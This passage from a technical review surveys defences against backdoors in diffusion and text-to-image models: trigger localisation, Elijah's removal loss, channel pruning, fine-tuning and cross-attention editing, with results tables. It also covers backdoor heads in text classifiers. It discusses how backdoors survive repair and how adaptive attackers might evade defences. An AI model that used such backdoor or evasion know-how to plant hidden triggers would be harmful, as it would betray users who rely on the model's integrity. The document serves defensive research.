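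T2IShield, an early defence of this type, looks for signs of a backdoor in the cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each word affects each region of the image. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, describe the sign it looks for as "assimilation" among these maps. They argue that a defence that relies on one such sign may miss attacks that work differently.

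Their own method, NDDL, learns how generation normally proceeds and measures departures from it. At each timestep it summarises the state of the model in a short vector $r_t$ (not to be confused with the trigger $r$ above). The vector combines statistics of the cross-attention maps, the half-formed latent image and the predicted noise. A small network, trained only on harmless prompts, predicts the next vector $\hat r_{t+1}$ from the current one. The error at that step, for vectors of length $d$, is

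$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert r_{t+1} - \hat r_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

NDDL averages this error over short windows of timesteps and takes the largest average as the prompt's anomaly score, $S(p)$. It uses short windows because a backdoor may disturb only part of the sequence, and averaging over the whole sequence would dilute the disturbance. A prompt is suspicious if its score is well above those of harmless prompts.

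To localise the trigger, NDDL replaces the words of the suspicious prompt one at a time with words that carry little meaning, and generates again. If $p^{(i\to v)}$ is the prompt with word $i$ replaced by the filler word $v$, the score for word $i$ is

$$C_i = S(p) - \operatorname*{median}_{v}\; S\big(p^{(i\to v)}\big)$$

A large $C_i$ means that the anomaly mostly disappears when the word is removed, so NDDL labels the word as part of the trigger. A single filler word might itself disturb the image or interact with the backdoor, so the formula takes the median over several. Li and colleagues also test the fillers on harmless prompts beforehand and discard any that change the score noticeably.

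If an EvilEdit backdoor is triggered by "beautiful cat", then replacing "photo" in the prompt "a photo of a beautiful cat" should leave the score high. Replacing either "beautiful" or "cat" breaks the phrase and should lower the score, so NDDL would mark both words. Li and colleagues tested the method on triggers including an invisible character, a Cyrillic letter, two-word phrases and a whole sentence, using 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack. They report that it locates triggers better than existing defences do.

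Replacing one word at a time works when every word of the trigger is necessary. With a backdoor such as SemBD's, the prompt may keep enough of its meaning to activate the backdoor whichever word is replaced, in which case no word will stand out.

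## Fine-tuning on clean images and against the recovered trigger

Many owners fine-tune a downloaded model to adapt it to their own pictures, but this does not reliably remove a backdoor. An and colleagues fine-tuned DDPMs with BadDiffusion backdoors on 10 per cent of the clean training data, and the ASR stayed close to 100 per cent throughout. The result was the same for all three pairs of trigger and target they tried (a stop sign with a hat, a stop sign with a box, and a box with a hat). Their own repair brought the ASR on the same models to zero within five epochs, or passes through the data.

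### Why clean images put little pressure on a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean images repeats the ordinary training loss, which the attacker has already minimised to keep the model's ordinary pictures good. Write the attacker's objective as $L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{poison}}$. If the attack succeeded on both counts, the weights are near a minimum of each term, so

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}} \approx 0$$

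Further training on $L_{\text{clean}}$ alone then produces very little systematic change in the weights.

Clean training is also very unlikely to include a triggered input by accident. At timestep $T$, the share of ordinary draws that land closer to the trigger $r$ than to zero is $\Phi(-\lVert r\rVert/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a white patch of five by five pixels, with the value 1 in all three colour channels, $\lVert r\rVert = \sqrt{75} \approx 8.7$, so the share is below one in 100,000.

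Clean training can therefore weaken the backdoor only as a side effect, by changing weights that the model uses for both clean and triggered inputs. This effect should grow as the weights move further from the values the attacker left. Teaching a model a new subject or style moves them further than extra training on the original data does, so a test like An and colleagues' may understate how much an owner's fine-tuning would weaken the backdoor.

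In *Awakening the Hydra* (May 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning weakened backdoors without promptly erasing them. Their attack, Hydra, plants many backdoors in one Stable Diffusion model. Each pairs a rare trigger word with an object, so that a prompt for sunglasses, for example, produces a sandwich when the trigger word precedes "sunglass". Hydra trains both the text encoder and the denoiser, which the researchers argue makes the backdoors more durable. When they kept fine-tuning the backdoored model as a later user might, the attack success rate (ASR) fell gradually with more updates, while accuracy on clean prompts stayed fairly stable.

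LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, weakened the backdoors less than training all the weights did. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction $BA$ beside it, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. The matrices $B$ and $A$ are thin, which limits how much the layer can change. The attacker's weights also stay in place, so a user who later detaches the LoRA gets the backdoored model back.

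Even much heavier retraining may leave a backdoor working. In another experiment, Wang, Zhang and colleagues implanted Hydra and then ran five other attacks on the same model, one after another. By human judgement, Hydra's ASR was 89.2 per cent afterwards, compared with 98.8 per cent when it was the only attack. Several of the other attacks had much larger drops in ASR when they were implanted first, so durability depends on how the attacker implanted the backdoor. A model's owner would not know which kind of backdoor it contained, or when to stop training.

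### Elijah's removal loss

A more direct repair puts the trigger into the training. Once An and colleagues have an inverted trigger $\tau$, they train the denoiser to respond to triggered noise as it would to the same noise without the trigger. The general form of this loss, with $M_\theta$ for the denoiser and $x_c^t$ for a clean input at timestep $t$, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_c^t}\,\lVert M_\theta(x_c^t + \lambda^t\tau,\ t) - M_\theta(x_c^t,\ t) \rVert$$

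As in the search for the trigger, they simplify this by working only at timestep $T$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert M_\theta(\epsilon + \tau,\ T) - M_\theta(\epsilon,\ T) \rVert$$

With this version, training can reduce the loss without removing the backdoor. In the one-pixel example from the previous section, the trigger is 2. Suppose the noise is 0.3. The denoiser returns about 0.3 on ordinary noise. Adding the trigger makes the input 2.3, and a BadDiffusion backdoor makes the output 1.3, which is the noise plus half the trigger. The loss is the gap between 1.3 and 0.3. Training could close this gap by lowering the triggered output to 0.3, which is the repair the owner wants. It could also raise the output on ordinary noise to 1.3, in which case the model would treat all noise as though the trigger were present and its ordinary pictures would get worse.

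An and colleagues prevent this with a frozen copy of the backdoored model, $M_f$, whose weights never change. The removal loss becomes

$$L_{\text{remove}} = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert M_\theta(\epsilon + \tau,\ T) - M_f(\epsilon,\ T) \rVert$$

The second number is now fixed at 0.3, and only the first can change. The copy of the backdoored model can serve as the standard of good behaviour because it only receives noise without the trigger, on which it behaves well.

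The repaired model differs from a clean one in some respects. A clean denoiser that received 2.3 at timestep $T$ would return a value close to 2.3, whereas the removal loss trains the repaired model to return 0.3, the output for the same noise without the trigger. Either output breaks the pattern that a BadDiffusion backdoor depends on.

The repair trains the denoiser only at $T$, but its success suggests that what the denoiser learns there carries over to the following timesteps. An effect confined to $T$ should be too small to remove the backdoor. Under the usual schedule of 1,000 timesteps, the sampler multiplies the denoiser's first prediction by about 0.02 before subtracting it, so removing half a trigger from that prediction changes the next image by about one per cent of the trigger. The backdoor could still steer the image to its target over the remaining 999 steps. It is plausible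 that the effect carries over, since the same network weights are used at every timestep, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

### The two losses that protect ordinary images

The weights that respond to triggered noise also respond to ordinary noise, so lowering the first output may lower the second by accident. A second loss holds the ordinary output where it was:

$$L_{\text{hold}} = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert M_\theta(\epsilon,\ T) - M_f(\epsilon,\ T) \rVert$$

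The frozen copy helps because it was trained on the full training set, most of which the defender no longer has. Without this term, only the small set of clean images would keep the removal loss from changing the model's ordinary behaviour at $T$. An and colleagues give this reasoning but do not test the term separately, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

Both losses need nothing but random noise, and they work quickly. In one test they stopped the attacker's trigger from working within 20 updates, although a new search then found another pattern that still produced the target. Longer training might have dealt with that pattern too, but An and colleagues expected many more updates to damage the model's ordinary images. Neither loss looks at any timestep other than $T$, so nothing prevents the rest of the denoising sequence from deteriorating. They therefore added the ordinary diffusion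 loss on clean images, $L_{\text{train}}$, which covers every timestep. The three terms have equal weight:

$$L = L_{\text{remove}} + L_{\text{hold}} + L_{\text{train}}$$

Each update draws clean images and fresh noise. It runs the model on the noise with and without $\tau$, runs the frozen copy on the noise without $\tau$, and takes one gradient step on the sum of the losses. Dropping $L_{\text{remove}}$ and $L_{\text{hold}}$ reduces the procedure to fine-tuning on clean images, which left the ASR near 100 per cent.

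### Results on 296 backdoored models

When An and colleagues published Elijah in 2023, they did not compare it with other removal methods for diffusion models because they knew of none. They repaired 296 backdoored models, once each, and measured the changes on 2,048 generated images per model. The table gives each change relative to the backdoored model's score. An ASR change of −100 per cent means the attack never succeeded after the repair, and a positive FID change means ordinary images became worse.

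| Attack | Model | Change in ASR | Change in SSIM to the target | Change in clean FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −100% | −99% | 0% |
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, faces | −100% | −100% | +10% |
| TrojDiff | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −100% | −96% | +4% |
| TrojDiff | DDIM, CIFAR-10 | −100% | −96% | +3% |
| VillanDiffusion | Score-based (NCSN), CIFAR-10 | −96% | −90% | +17% |
| VillanDiffusion | Latent diffusion, faces | −100% | −99% | −31% |
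| VillanDiffusion | Fast samplers, CIFAR-10 | −100% | −100% | +17% |
| Reported average | | −99% | −97% | +3% |

Only the score-based models kept a trace of the backdoor. The effect on image quality varied much more between models. The reported average rise in FID of 3 per cent is the unweighted mean of the seven rows, and it is this low because the latent diffusion models' FID improved by 31 per cent. Without them, the average rise is about 8.5 per cent. Since the baseline is the backdoored model, the improvement could mean that the attack had damaged the latent diffusion models and the extra training undid some of the damage.

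An and colleagues attribute the larger rises to two causes. The face models are bigger and work on bigger images, and the score-based models and those with fast samplers are more sensitive to training on small datasets. Across eleven fast samplers, the rise ranged from 14 to 25 per cent.

An and colleagues also varied the size of a TrojDiff trigger from three to nine pixels across. The repair removed every backdoor, and FID rose by between 2 and 11 per cent, with no clear relation to trigger size. When they varied BadDiffusion's poisoning rate from 5 to 90 per cent, the repair again removed every backdoor, but the change in FID varied erratically between −11 and +20 per cent as the rate increased. Differences of this size between single models may be partly chance, so the 4 per cent rise for TrojDiff and the 10 per cent rise for the face models need not reflect a real difference between the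 two.

The repair also worked on an inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of a picture. BadDiffusion can make such a model return the target when the damaged picture contains the trigger. Elijah removed that backdoor completely and left the model's inpainting ability almost unchanged.

### An independent test

*BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of nine attacks and four defences, reports much less even results. Lin, Zhou and colleagues ran Elijah on CIFAR-10 models with four kinds of noise trigger, including one from InviBackdoor, an attack that optimises its trigger to be hard to see and that the Elijah paper does not cover. They measured the mean squared error between triggered images and the target, which a successful repair should raise, rather than counting successes. The table's scores after repair are the scores before repair plus the reported changes.

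| Attack | Error to target, before | Error to target, after | Clean FID, before | Clean FID, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 0.36 | 18.21 | 18.57 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 0.11 | 19.71 | 31.36 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.16 | 13.50 | 15.03 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 0.095 | 58.19 | 18.93 |

The BadDiffusion result agrees with the original paper. Triggered images moved far from the target, with almost no loss of quality. VillanDiffusion's triggered images also moved away from the target, but less far, and the FID rose by 11 per cent.

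The TrojDiff result conflicts with An and colleagues' figures, because the triggered images hardly changed and the clean FID rose by 59 per cent instead of 3 or 4. One possible reason is the form of the removal loss. A denoiser with a TrojDiff backdoor already predicts plain noise on triggered inputs, which is roughly the target of the removal loss, so there is no offset of the BadDiffusion kind to remove. The loss can still act on a difference of scale, because TrojDiff shrinks the noise under its trigger, and on any errors left from the attacker's training. That could be enough to remove the backdoor in only some models. The trigger may also matter, since Lin and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty picture into the whole noise array, while An and colleagues' tests of trigger size used a small white square. The choice of measure can also make the same repair look better or worse. An ASR with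 a fixed threshold can drop to zero when images move just past the threshold, even though the average error barely changes.

The InviBackdoor row is more worrying. The attack had badly damaged the model's ordinary images, and Elijah's training restored them, reducing the FID by two thirds, but the error to the target did not change. An owner who checked only ordinary images would have concluded that the repair had gone very well. One would expect this pattern if the search had returned a trigger with no effect on this backdoor, because $L_{\text{remove}}$ would have had nothing to correct and $L_{\text{train}}$ would have worked as ordinary fine-tuning.

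Lin and colleagues tested each attack with one trigger and one target, so their results are weaker evidence than the original ones of how often the repair works. The results still show that near-total removal on 296 models does not extend to every noise trigger, and Lin and colleagues call the defence's performance limited.

### Using the backdoored model's own images

Only $L_{\text{train}}$ needs images, and images generated by the backdoored model can replace real ones. When An and colleagues compared real and generated images on the three trigger-target pairs from the fine-tuning test, the ASR and SSIM curves coincided, and FID followed a similar trend.

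The substitution works because $L_{\text{train}}$ only has to preserve the denoiser's ordinary predictions at all timesteps while the removal loss changes its response to the trigger. It does not have to teach the model anything new about dogs or faces, so images from the model's own clean distribution are a natural choice. The generated images don't need to contain any information about the trigger, because $\tau$ supplies it. The search for the trigger needs no images either, so a defender can carry out the whole procedure with only the weights.

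Training on generated images can preserve the quality a model still has, but it cannot restore quality that the attack destroyed. This hardly matters for BadDiffusion models, whose ordinary images are nearly as good as a clean model's or slightly better. But a model like the InviBackdoor one, which had a clean FID of 58 before the defense, would be training on its own poor images, so its owner would do better to use real ones.

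### An attacker who knows the repair

An and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows exactly how Elijah works and adds its removal loss to the attack's own training, so that the finished model already satisfies it. The attack failed because the two objectives conflict. In the one-pixel example, BadDiffusion requires an output of 1.3 on triggered noise and the removal loss requires 0.3, so no setting of the weights can satisfy both. A compromise weakens the offset that the sampler has to follow to reach the target.

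The contradiction exists only when both losses use the same pattern. An attacker could train the model to ignore patterns that the search is likely to return, and keep a trigger that is very different from them. A large network might satisfy both losses, since they would then apply to different inputs. An attacker could also leave the removal loss alone and choose a trigger that defeats the inversion, as some of the harder triggers in the previous section do. An and colleagues' experiment rules out one direct way of making a backdoor resistant to their repair. It provides little evidence about attacks on the search that supplies $\tau$, the part other groups have found easiest to break.

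### Later repairs that train against an inverted trigger

Much of the later work on noise triggers, such as *TERD* and Truong and Le's PureDiffusion, has concentrated on finding the trigger. Elijah's three losses do not depend on how the defender found $\tau$, so a pattern from either method could replace Elijah's own. A pattern that reliably produces the target should give $L_{\text{remove}}$ more to correct, and the gain should be largest where Elijah's search is weakest. However, even a perfect search would not help against TrojDiff if the loss itself is poorly suited to that attack.

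Similar repairs to Elijah's exist for CLIP, but they address triggers in CLIP's input images, so they do not repair a diffusion model. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) searches for a trigger for each class the model can recognise, picks the class whose trigger looks most anomalous, adds that trigger to clean images and fine-tunes the model to label them correctly. This reduced the ASR to below 10 per cent. The defender needs a small set of labelled images. A diffusion model has no labels, so Elijah uses the frozen copy's prediction in place of the correct label.

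*InverTune* (2025), which also works on CLIP-type models, uses the inverted trigger to decide which parts of the model to train. It feeds the trigger to the model, observes which internal components react, and focuses the tuning on those. Elijah updates the whole denoiser, so the repair can have side effects on every weight, even though only a few may need to change.

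## Pruning channels, neurons and attention heads

A defender who prunes a model looks for the few parts of the network that produce the backdoor behaviour and deletes them.

Pruning can only work well if the backdoor depends on a small set of units that ordinary images can do without. Earlier research found such units in image classifiers, where some neurons stay nearly dormant on clean inputs and become very active when the trigger appears. Lin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in diffusion models by measuring the difference between each neuron's responses to clean and triggered inputs. In a DDPM with a BadDiffusion backdoor, some neurons in the first three convolutional layers responded much more strongly to triggered noise. The difference was largest at the start of generation and shrank as denoising went on. The pattern was less clear in Stable Diffusion with a DreamBooth backdoor,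 where neurons differed little from one another at first and distinct ones emerged only later in denoising.

Lin and colleagues say only that the DDPM result may point to a small set of backdoor neurons. A neuron can respond to the trigger without helping to produce the target, so removing the neurons and checking whether the backdoor still works is a stronger test.

### Methods carried over from classifiers

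A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure this difference directly, so classifier defences use other measures to guess which neurons the trigger would change most. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) discusses several of these defences. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean data, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes those most sensitive to adversarial noise, and Channel Lipschitzness Pruning removes those with large weights.

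In 2022, Chou and colleagues tried ANP on their own BadDiffusion models, to detect backdoors rather than remove them. ANP assumes that a backdoored classifier collapses to the attacker's class when suitable noise is added to its weights. A backdoored diffusion model with noisy weights might similarly generate the attacker's target image without the trigger. They measured how close the generated images came to the true target, which a real defender would not have. Larger perturbations usually brought the images closer, but the method was unstable. Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002 made the error explode, and they warned that this instability could make their version of the defence ineffective.

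Later attack papers used ANP as a repair, with poor results. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) applied it to a DDPM with the DIFF2 backdoor and gave the defender the full clean dataset. The diffusion model here protects a classifier, so utility is measured by the classifier's accuracy on clean inputs. At one learning rate, clean accuracy had fallen below 25 per cent by the time the ASR fell below 20 per cent. At a higher learning rate, the ASR came close to zero, but clean accuracy dropped to about 10 per cent. The paper argues that the backdoor and ordinary denoising share the same neurons, so pruning one always harms the other.

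*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced InviBackdoor, found ANP completely ineffective against the attack's hidden noise triggers. Elijah and fine-tuning on clean data also failed. Lin and colleagues likewise found that Elijah failed against InviBackdoor.

Fine-Pruning has done little better on a diffusion model that generates molecules as graphs. In *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025), the defender pruned the model and then fine-tuned it on clean data for five epochs. The attack success rate was still 95 per cent with 10 per cent of the model pruned, 67 per cent with 20 per cent pruned and 54 per cent with 30 per cent pruned. With 30 per cent pruned, the share of valid outputs on clean inputs had fallen to 86 per cent.

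### Zeroed weights and removed channels

Pruning methods also differ in what they do to the parts they select. Unstructured pruning sets chosen weights to zero without changing the network's shape. Structural pruning removes whole channels, which are the feature maps that a convolutional layer computes. Removing a channel deletes the weights that compute it and its connections to the next layer, so the network becomes smaller.

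Jiang and colleagues found that backdoors tended to return when they fine-tuned a model after unstructured pruning. In one example, they took a BadDiffusion model whose trigger was a stop sign and set the trigger-sensitive channels to zero without removing them from the network. This changed the backdoor but did not eliminate it, and the target image began to appear even when the starting noise contained no trigger. Such a repair would leave the model's owner worse off, because ordinary users would now see the attacker's image.

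The backdoor probably returns because fine-tuning can change weights that were set to zero. If a channel served both ordinary images and the backdoor, rebuilding it can improve the model's fit to clean training images, and the response to the trigger may return with the useful part. Deleting a channel leaves no weights to rebuild. The remaining channels could in principle take over its role in the backdoor, but training on clean images does little to encourage this. Jiang and colleagues show the altered backdoor only through sample images from one model, so it remains unclear how often backdoors return and how strongly.

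### How Diff-Cleanse chooses channels

The first stage of Diff-Cleanse inverts the trigger by searching for a pattern that makes the outputs alike. The second stage removes channels that matter a great deal when this pattern is present but little when it is absent.

To measure how much a weight matters, one could set it to zero and see how far the loss changes. Doing so for every weight would take far too long, so Jiang and colleagues use a first-order Taylor approximation. For weight $k$ of channel $i$,

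$$\big|L(\theta \text{ with } \theta_{ik}=0) - L(\theta)\big| \approx \left|\theta_{ik}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{ik}}\right|$$

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 would score 0.1. One pass of backpropagation supplies the gradients for all the weights at once. The score of a channel adds up the scores of its weights, with the gradients summed over a range of timesteps:

$$I_i = \sum_k \left|\theta_{ik} \sum_{t > t_{\min}} \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial \theta_{ik}}\right|$$

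The method computes this score twice, once on clean inputs ($I_i^{c}$) and once on inputs with the inverted trigger ($I_i^{b}$), and ranks the channels in each layer by $I_i^{b} - I_i^{c}$. It then removes the top one or two per cent.

To construct the triggered inputs, the defender has to guess how the attacker increased the trigger's strength over the timesteps. Jiang and colleagues assume it rises linearly from almost zero to 1. The guess hardly matters, because they use only timesteps above 950 out of 1,000, where the assumed strength is already above 0.95. They use the ordinary loss, which measures how well the denoiser predicts only the noise. A denoiser with a BadDiffusion backdoor predicts the noise plus about half the trigger, so its loss is high, and the channels that produce the trigger part should receive large gradients.

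Using only these timesteps might make a channel look dispensable when it matters mainly for fine detail near the end of generation. Jiang and colleagues still removed the backdoor completely with every cut-off they tried, on one model for each of the three attacks. They infer that the same channels remain sensitive to the trigger throughout generation.

The score also explains why a weak inverted trigger is good enough for pruning. Jiang and colleagues pruned models using patterns of varying effectiveness, and the ASR of the real trigger fell close to zero even when the pattern seldom produced the target. A pattern can identify the right channels as long as it excites them more than clean noise does, even if it can't reliably steer the whole denoising sequence to the target image.

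### Fine-tuning the pruned model

Removing channels damages ordinary images a little, so the last step is further training. Write $\theta$ for the weights of the unpruned model and $\theta'$ for those of the pruned one. The recovery loss adds a second term to the usual one:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t, t)\rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t, t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

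The second term trains the pruned model to match the unpruned model's predictions on clean inputs, much as Elijah uses a frozen copy of the backdoored model.

Jiang and colleagues compared this loss with the usual term alone on some of their models. Both gave the same ASR. Averaged over eight groups of models, FID rose by 5.3 points with the usual term alone and by 3.4 points with the added term, and the rise was smaller with the added term in every group. The difference was smallest for VillanDiffusion models with fast samplers on CIFAR-10 (1.89 points with the added term, 2.62 without) and largest for TrojDiff models with the DDIM sampler on faces (3.90 with, 6.34 without).

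The backdoored models generated the training images, 3,000 or 6,000 per model. Real images gave similar results in the two cases Jiang and colleagues compared. For a CIFAR-10 model, scoring and pruning took about a minute and fine-tuning took about 40 minutes on one data-centre GPU. Training such a model from scratch took 18 to 51 hours.

### Results by attack

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues adapted Diff-Pruning, a general method for making diffusion models smaller. It removes the channels that contribute least to clean images and does not use the trigger. The table shows the change in ASR (in percentage points), measured with the attacker's real trigger, and the rise in clean FID (in points).

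| Attack | Model | Change in ASR, both methods | Rise in FID, Diff-Pruning | Rise in FID, Diff-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −100 | 8.37 | 3.50 |
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, faces | −100 | 8.03 | 3.14 |
| VillanDiffusion | Fast samplers, CIFAR-10 | −96 | 4.38 | 2.76 |
| VillanDiffusion | Fast samplers, faces | −93 | 6.82 | 3.99 |
| VillanDiffusion | Score-based (NCSN), CIFAR-10 | −94 | 7.89 | 3.62 |
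| VillanDiffusion | Latent diffusion, faces | −96 | 6.45 | 3.83 |
| TrojDiff | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −100 | 6.44 | 4.05 |
| TrojDiff | DDIM, CIFAR-10 | −91 | 8.49 | 2.84 |
| TrojDiff | DDPM, faces | −89 | 5.51 | 3.16 |
| TrojDiff | DDIM, faces | −78 | 7.02 | 3.95 |

The −78 in the last row probably means that this backdoor worked only about 78 per cent of the time before the repair, not that the repair partly failed. The two methods have identical changes in ASR in all ten rows, and Jiang and colleagues report that both can fully remove the backdoor, so the ASR probably ended near zero in every row.

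The methods match on attack success rate because Jiang and colleagues used the smallest pruning ratio that eliminated the backdoor for each method. Diff-Cleanse needed to remove 1 to 2 per cent of the channels in each layer. Diff-Pruning needed to remove 13 per cent for most CIFAR-10 models, 7 per cent for DDPMs trained on faces and 5 per cent for latent diffusion models. At 2 per cent, Diff-Pruning left both the backdoor and the ordinary images largely intact. A real defender would not have the attacker's trigger and would have to choose the ratio by testing with the inverted trigger.

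Diff-Cleanse raised FID by about 3.5 points on average, half as much as Diff-Pruning did. An and colleagues reported percentages for Elijah instead of points. For a model that started with the clean FID of 18.21 that Lin and colleagues measured for BadDiffusion, a rise of 3.5 points would be about 19 per cent.

Jiang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows that the defender will look for trigger-sensitive channels. This attacker adds to the training loss a penalty that grows with the difference between the model's responses to clean and triggered noise. With a strong penalty, the model's ordinary images steadily worsened during training. With each of two weaker penalties, the attack succeeded, but Diff-Cleanse still detected the backdoor and reduced the ASR by 100 points, while FID rose by 3.0 or 3.8 points.

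This is a fairly easy test. The penalty compares the model's outputs, so individual channels inside the network could still respond differently. A BadDiffusion backdoor also needs the outputs to differ, which conflicts with the penalty and may be why the strong penalty ruined the model. A backdoor spread over many channels that the model needs to generate ordinary images would be a harder test.

### SemBD under pruning and fine-tuning

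Jiang and colleagues tested only models that take no prompt. Chen and colleagues pruned a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model containing their SemBD backdoor, which sits in the cross-attention key and value matrices and responds to the meaning of a prompt. They followed the Fine-Pruning approach and did not use the trigger to choose what to remove.

| Share pruned | ASR | Clean FID | CLIP score, clean prompts |
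|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23.83 | 25.32 |
| 10% | 98% | 27.06 | 24.49 |
| 20% | 100% | 27.16 | 24.13 |
| 30% | 97% | 27.26 | 23.23 |
| 40% | 63% | 29.52 | 21.89 |
| 50% | 0% | 47.53 | 17.36 |
| 60% | 0% | 45.10 | 18.40 |
| 70% | 0% | 35.46 | 20.58 |
| 80% | 0% | 40.33 | 20.35 |
| 90% | 0% | 64.48 | 16.42 |

Removing the first 10 per cent raised FID by 3.2 points, about as much as a complete Diff-Cleanse repair did on its own models, and left the backdoor working. Every ratio that stopped the backdoor raised FID by more than 11 points. The lower CLIP scores show that the images also matched their prompts less well, so some of the drop in ASR may reflect a general loss of the ability to follow prompts. The model with 70 per cent removed had better quality scores than the one with 50 per cent removed, so small differences between rows mean little.

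Chen and colleagues separately tested fine-tuning on clean data. SemBD's ASR stayed above 90 per cent throughout, whether they trained all the weights or used LoRA, whereas Hydra's ASR fell gradually with further training.

The mathematics of cross-attention suggests why. The keys are $K = W_k c$, so the gradient that a caption with text vector $c$ produces is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial K}\,c^{\top}$$

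An update of this form changes the matrix's response to other text vectors only to the extent that they overlap with $c$. Fine-tuning on captions that never describe the trigger scene should therefore leave the response to that scene mostly unchanged. Some overlap is inevitable because the trigger is made of ordinary things, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. But SemBD also trains the model to respond normally to incomplete versions of the scene, so fine-tuning on captions that mention only a cat or a garden has little to correct.

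### Why knowing the trigger changes the result

Suppose a layer has 100 channels and a backdoor depends on two of them, which also help a little with ordinary images. These two might be the 12th and 13th least important channels for ordinary images. A method that uses only clean images would then have to remove 13 channels to eliminate both, including 11 unrelated to the backdoor. Given a rough idea of what the trigger looks like, a method can remove just the two.

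A comparison of Diff-Pruning and Diff-Cleanse supports this explanation. Both were applied to the same kinds of backdoored model and followed by fine-tuning on generated images, but ranking channels with the inverted trigger cut the number to remove by more than half and halved the damage to image quality. This result also counts against the claim in *Watch the Watcher!* that pruning a backdoor always harms utility. The backdoor and normal image generation can share neurons to varying degrees, and ranking neurons without the trigger may make the overlap look greater than it is.

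The much larger gap between Diff-Cleanse and the SemBD results probably has other causes too. Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune the pruned model to restore its quality, and the backdoor may also be spread more widely. EvilEdit's closed-form edit adds a multiple of the trigger's text vector to every row of the matrix, so every output carries a little of the backdoor while also serving all other prompts. SemBD trains the same matrices towards a similar objective, so its backdoor may be spread similarly. If so, even a perfect ranking could not isolate the backdoor in one or two per cent of the units, and a defender would do better to correct the matrix than to prune it.

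### Attention heads and the text encoder

No published repair appears to prune attention heads or text-encoder neurons in a backdoored diffusion model. The closest work is on language models that classify text. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weighting of the input words, and in a backdoored model some heads shift that weight to the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) switched off such heads in models trained on IMDB film reviews. Removing the most influential type of head improved accuracy on triggered reviews by 22.29 per cent. The experiment was meant to show how much these heads contribute to the errors, and the paper does not propose it as a defence.

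Looking for shifted attention works less well when the trigger is a whole sentence, because the attention spreads over many words. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) therefore looks for heads whose attention patterns become unusually similar when the trigger is present, and combines this with a measure of each head's importance. CLIP's text encoder also has attention layers, so a similar search might find the heads behind a backdoor like that of Struppek and colleagues.

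## Editing cross-attention and text-encoder weights

A defender who knows which words activate a backdoor can change only what those words make the model draw, without removing any channels or attention heads. Researchers developed this kind of editing for concept erasure, to stop a model from producing a named artist's style, a celebrity or nudity. The same calculation can use a trigger phrase in place of the artist's name.

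### Why the new weights have a formula

A prompt affects the image through the key $W_k c$ and the value $W_v c$ that each cross-attention layer computes from a text vector $c$. To redirect a trigger, the defender needs to make its keys and values match those of some harmless text.

The keys and values are both linear in the weights, so the squared distance between the current output and the desired one is a quadratic function of the matrix. The defender can minimize this distance with ordinary algebra, without running the denoiser or computing gradients through it. The text vectors also stay the same at every timestep and for every sample of starting noise, so a key or value that the defender corrects once stays correct throughout generation.

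Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, built their method, UCE, on this. The user supplies an edit set $E$ of text vectors $c_i$, and pairs each with a destination concept $c_i^*$ whose output it should take over. A preserve set $P$ lists vectors $c_j$ whose output should not change. Write $W^{\text{old}}$ for the current key or value matrix and $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}c_i^*$ for the desired output. UCE then minimises

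$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} 2(W c_i - v_i^*)c_i^{\top} + \sum_{c_j \in P} 2(W c_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j)c_j^{\top} = 0$$

Moving the terms that contain $W$ to one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the answer:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{c_j \in P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

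The same formula applies to the keys and values in each layer, and Gandikota and colleagues report a total time of less than a minute. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that the formula works for any architecture whose cross-attention uses linear projections.

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole text space. Text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions, so the list needs at least 768 vectors. Gandikota and colleagues solve this by adding one artificial vector along each coordinate axis to the preserve set. This is equivalent to adding a penalty $\lambda\lVert W - W^{\text{old}}\rVert^2$, where $\lambda$ sets how much these extra vectors count. The penalty discourages large changes to any weight but does not protect any particular word.

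### A worked example

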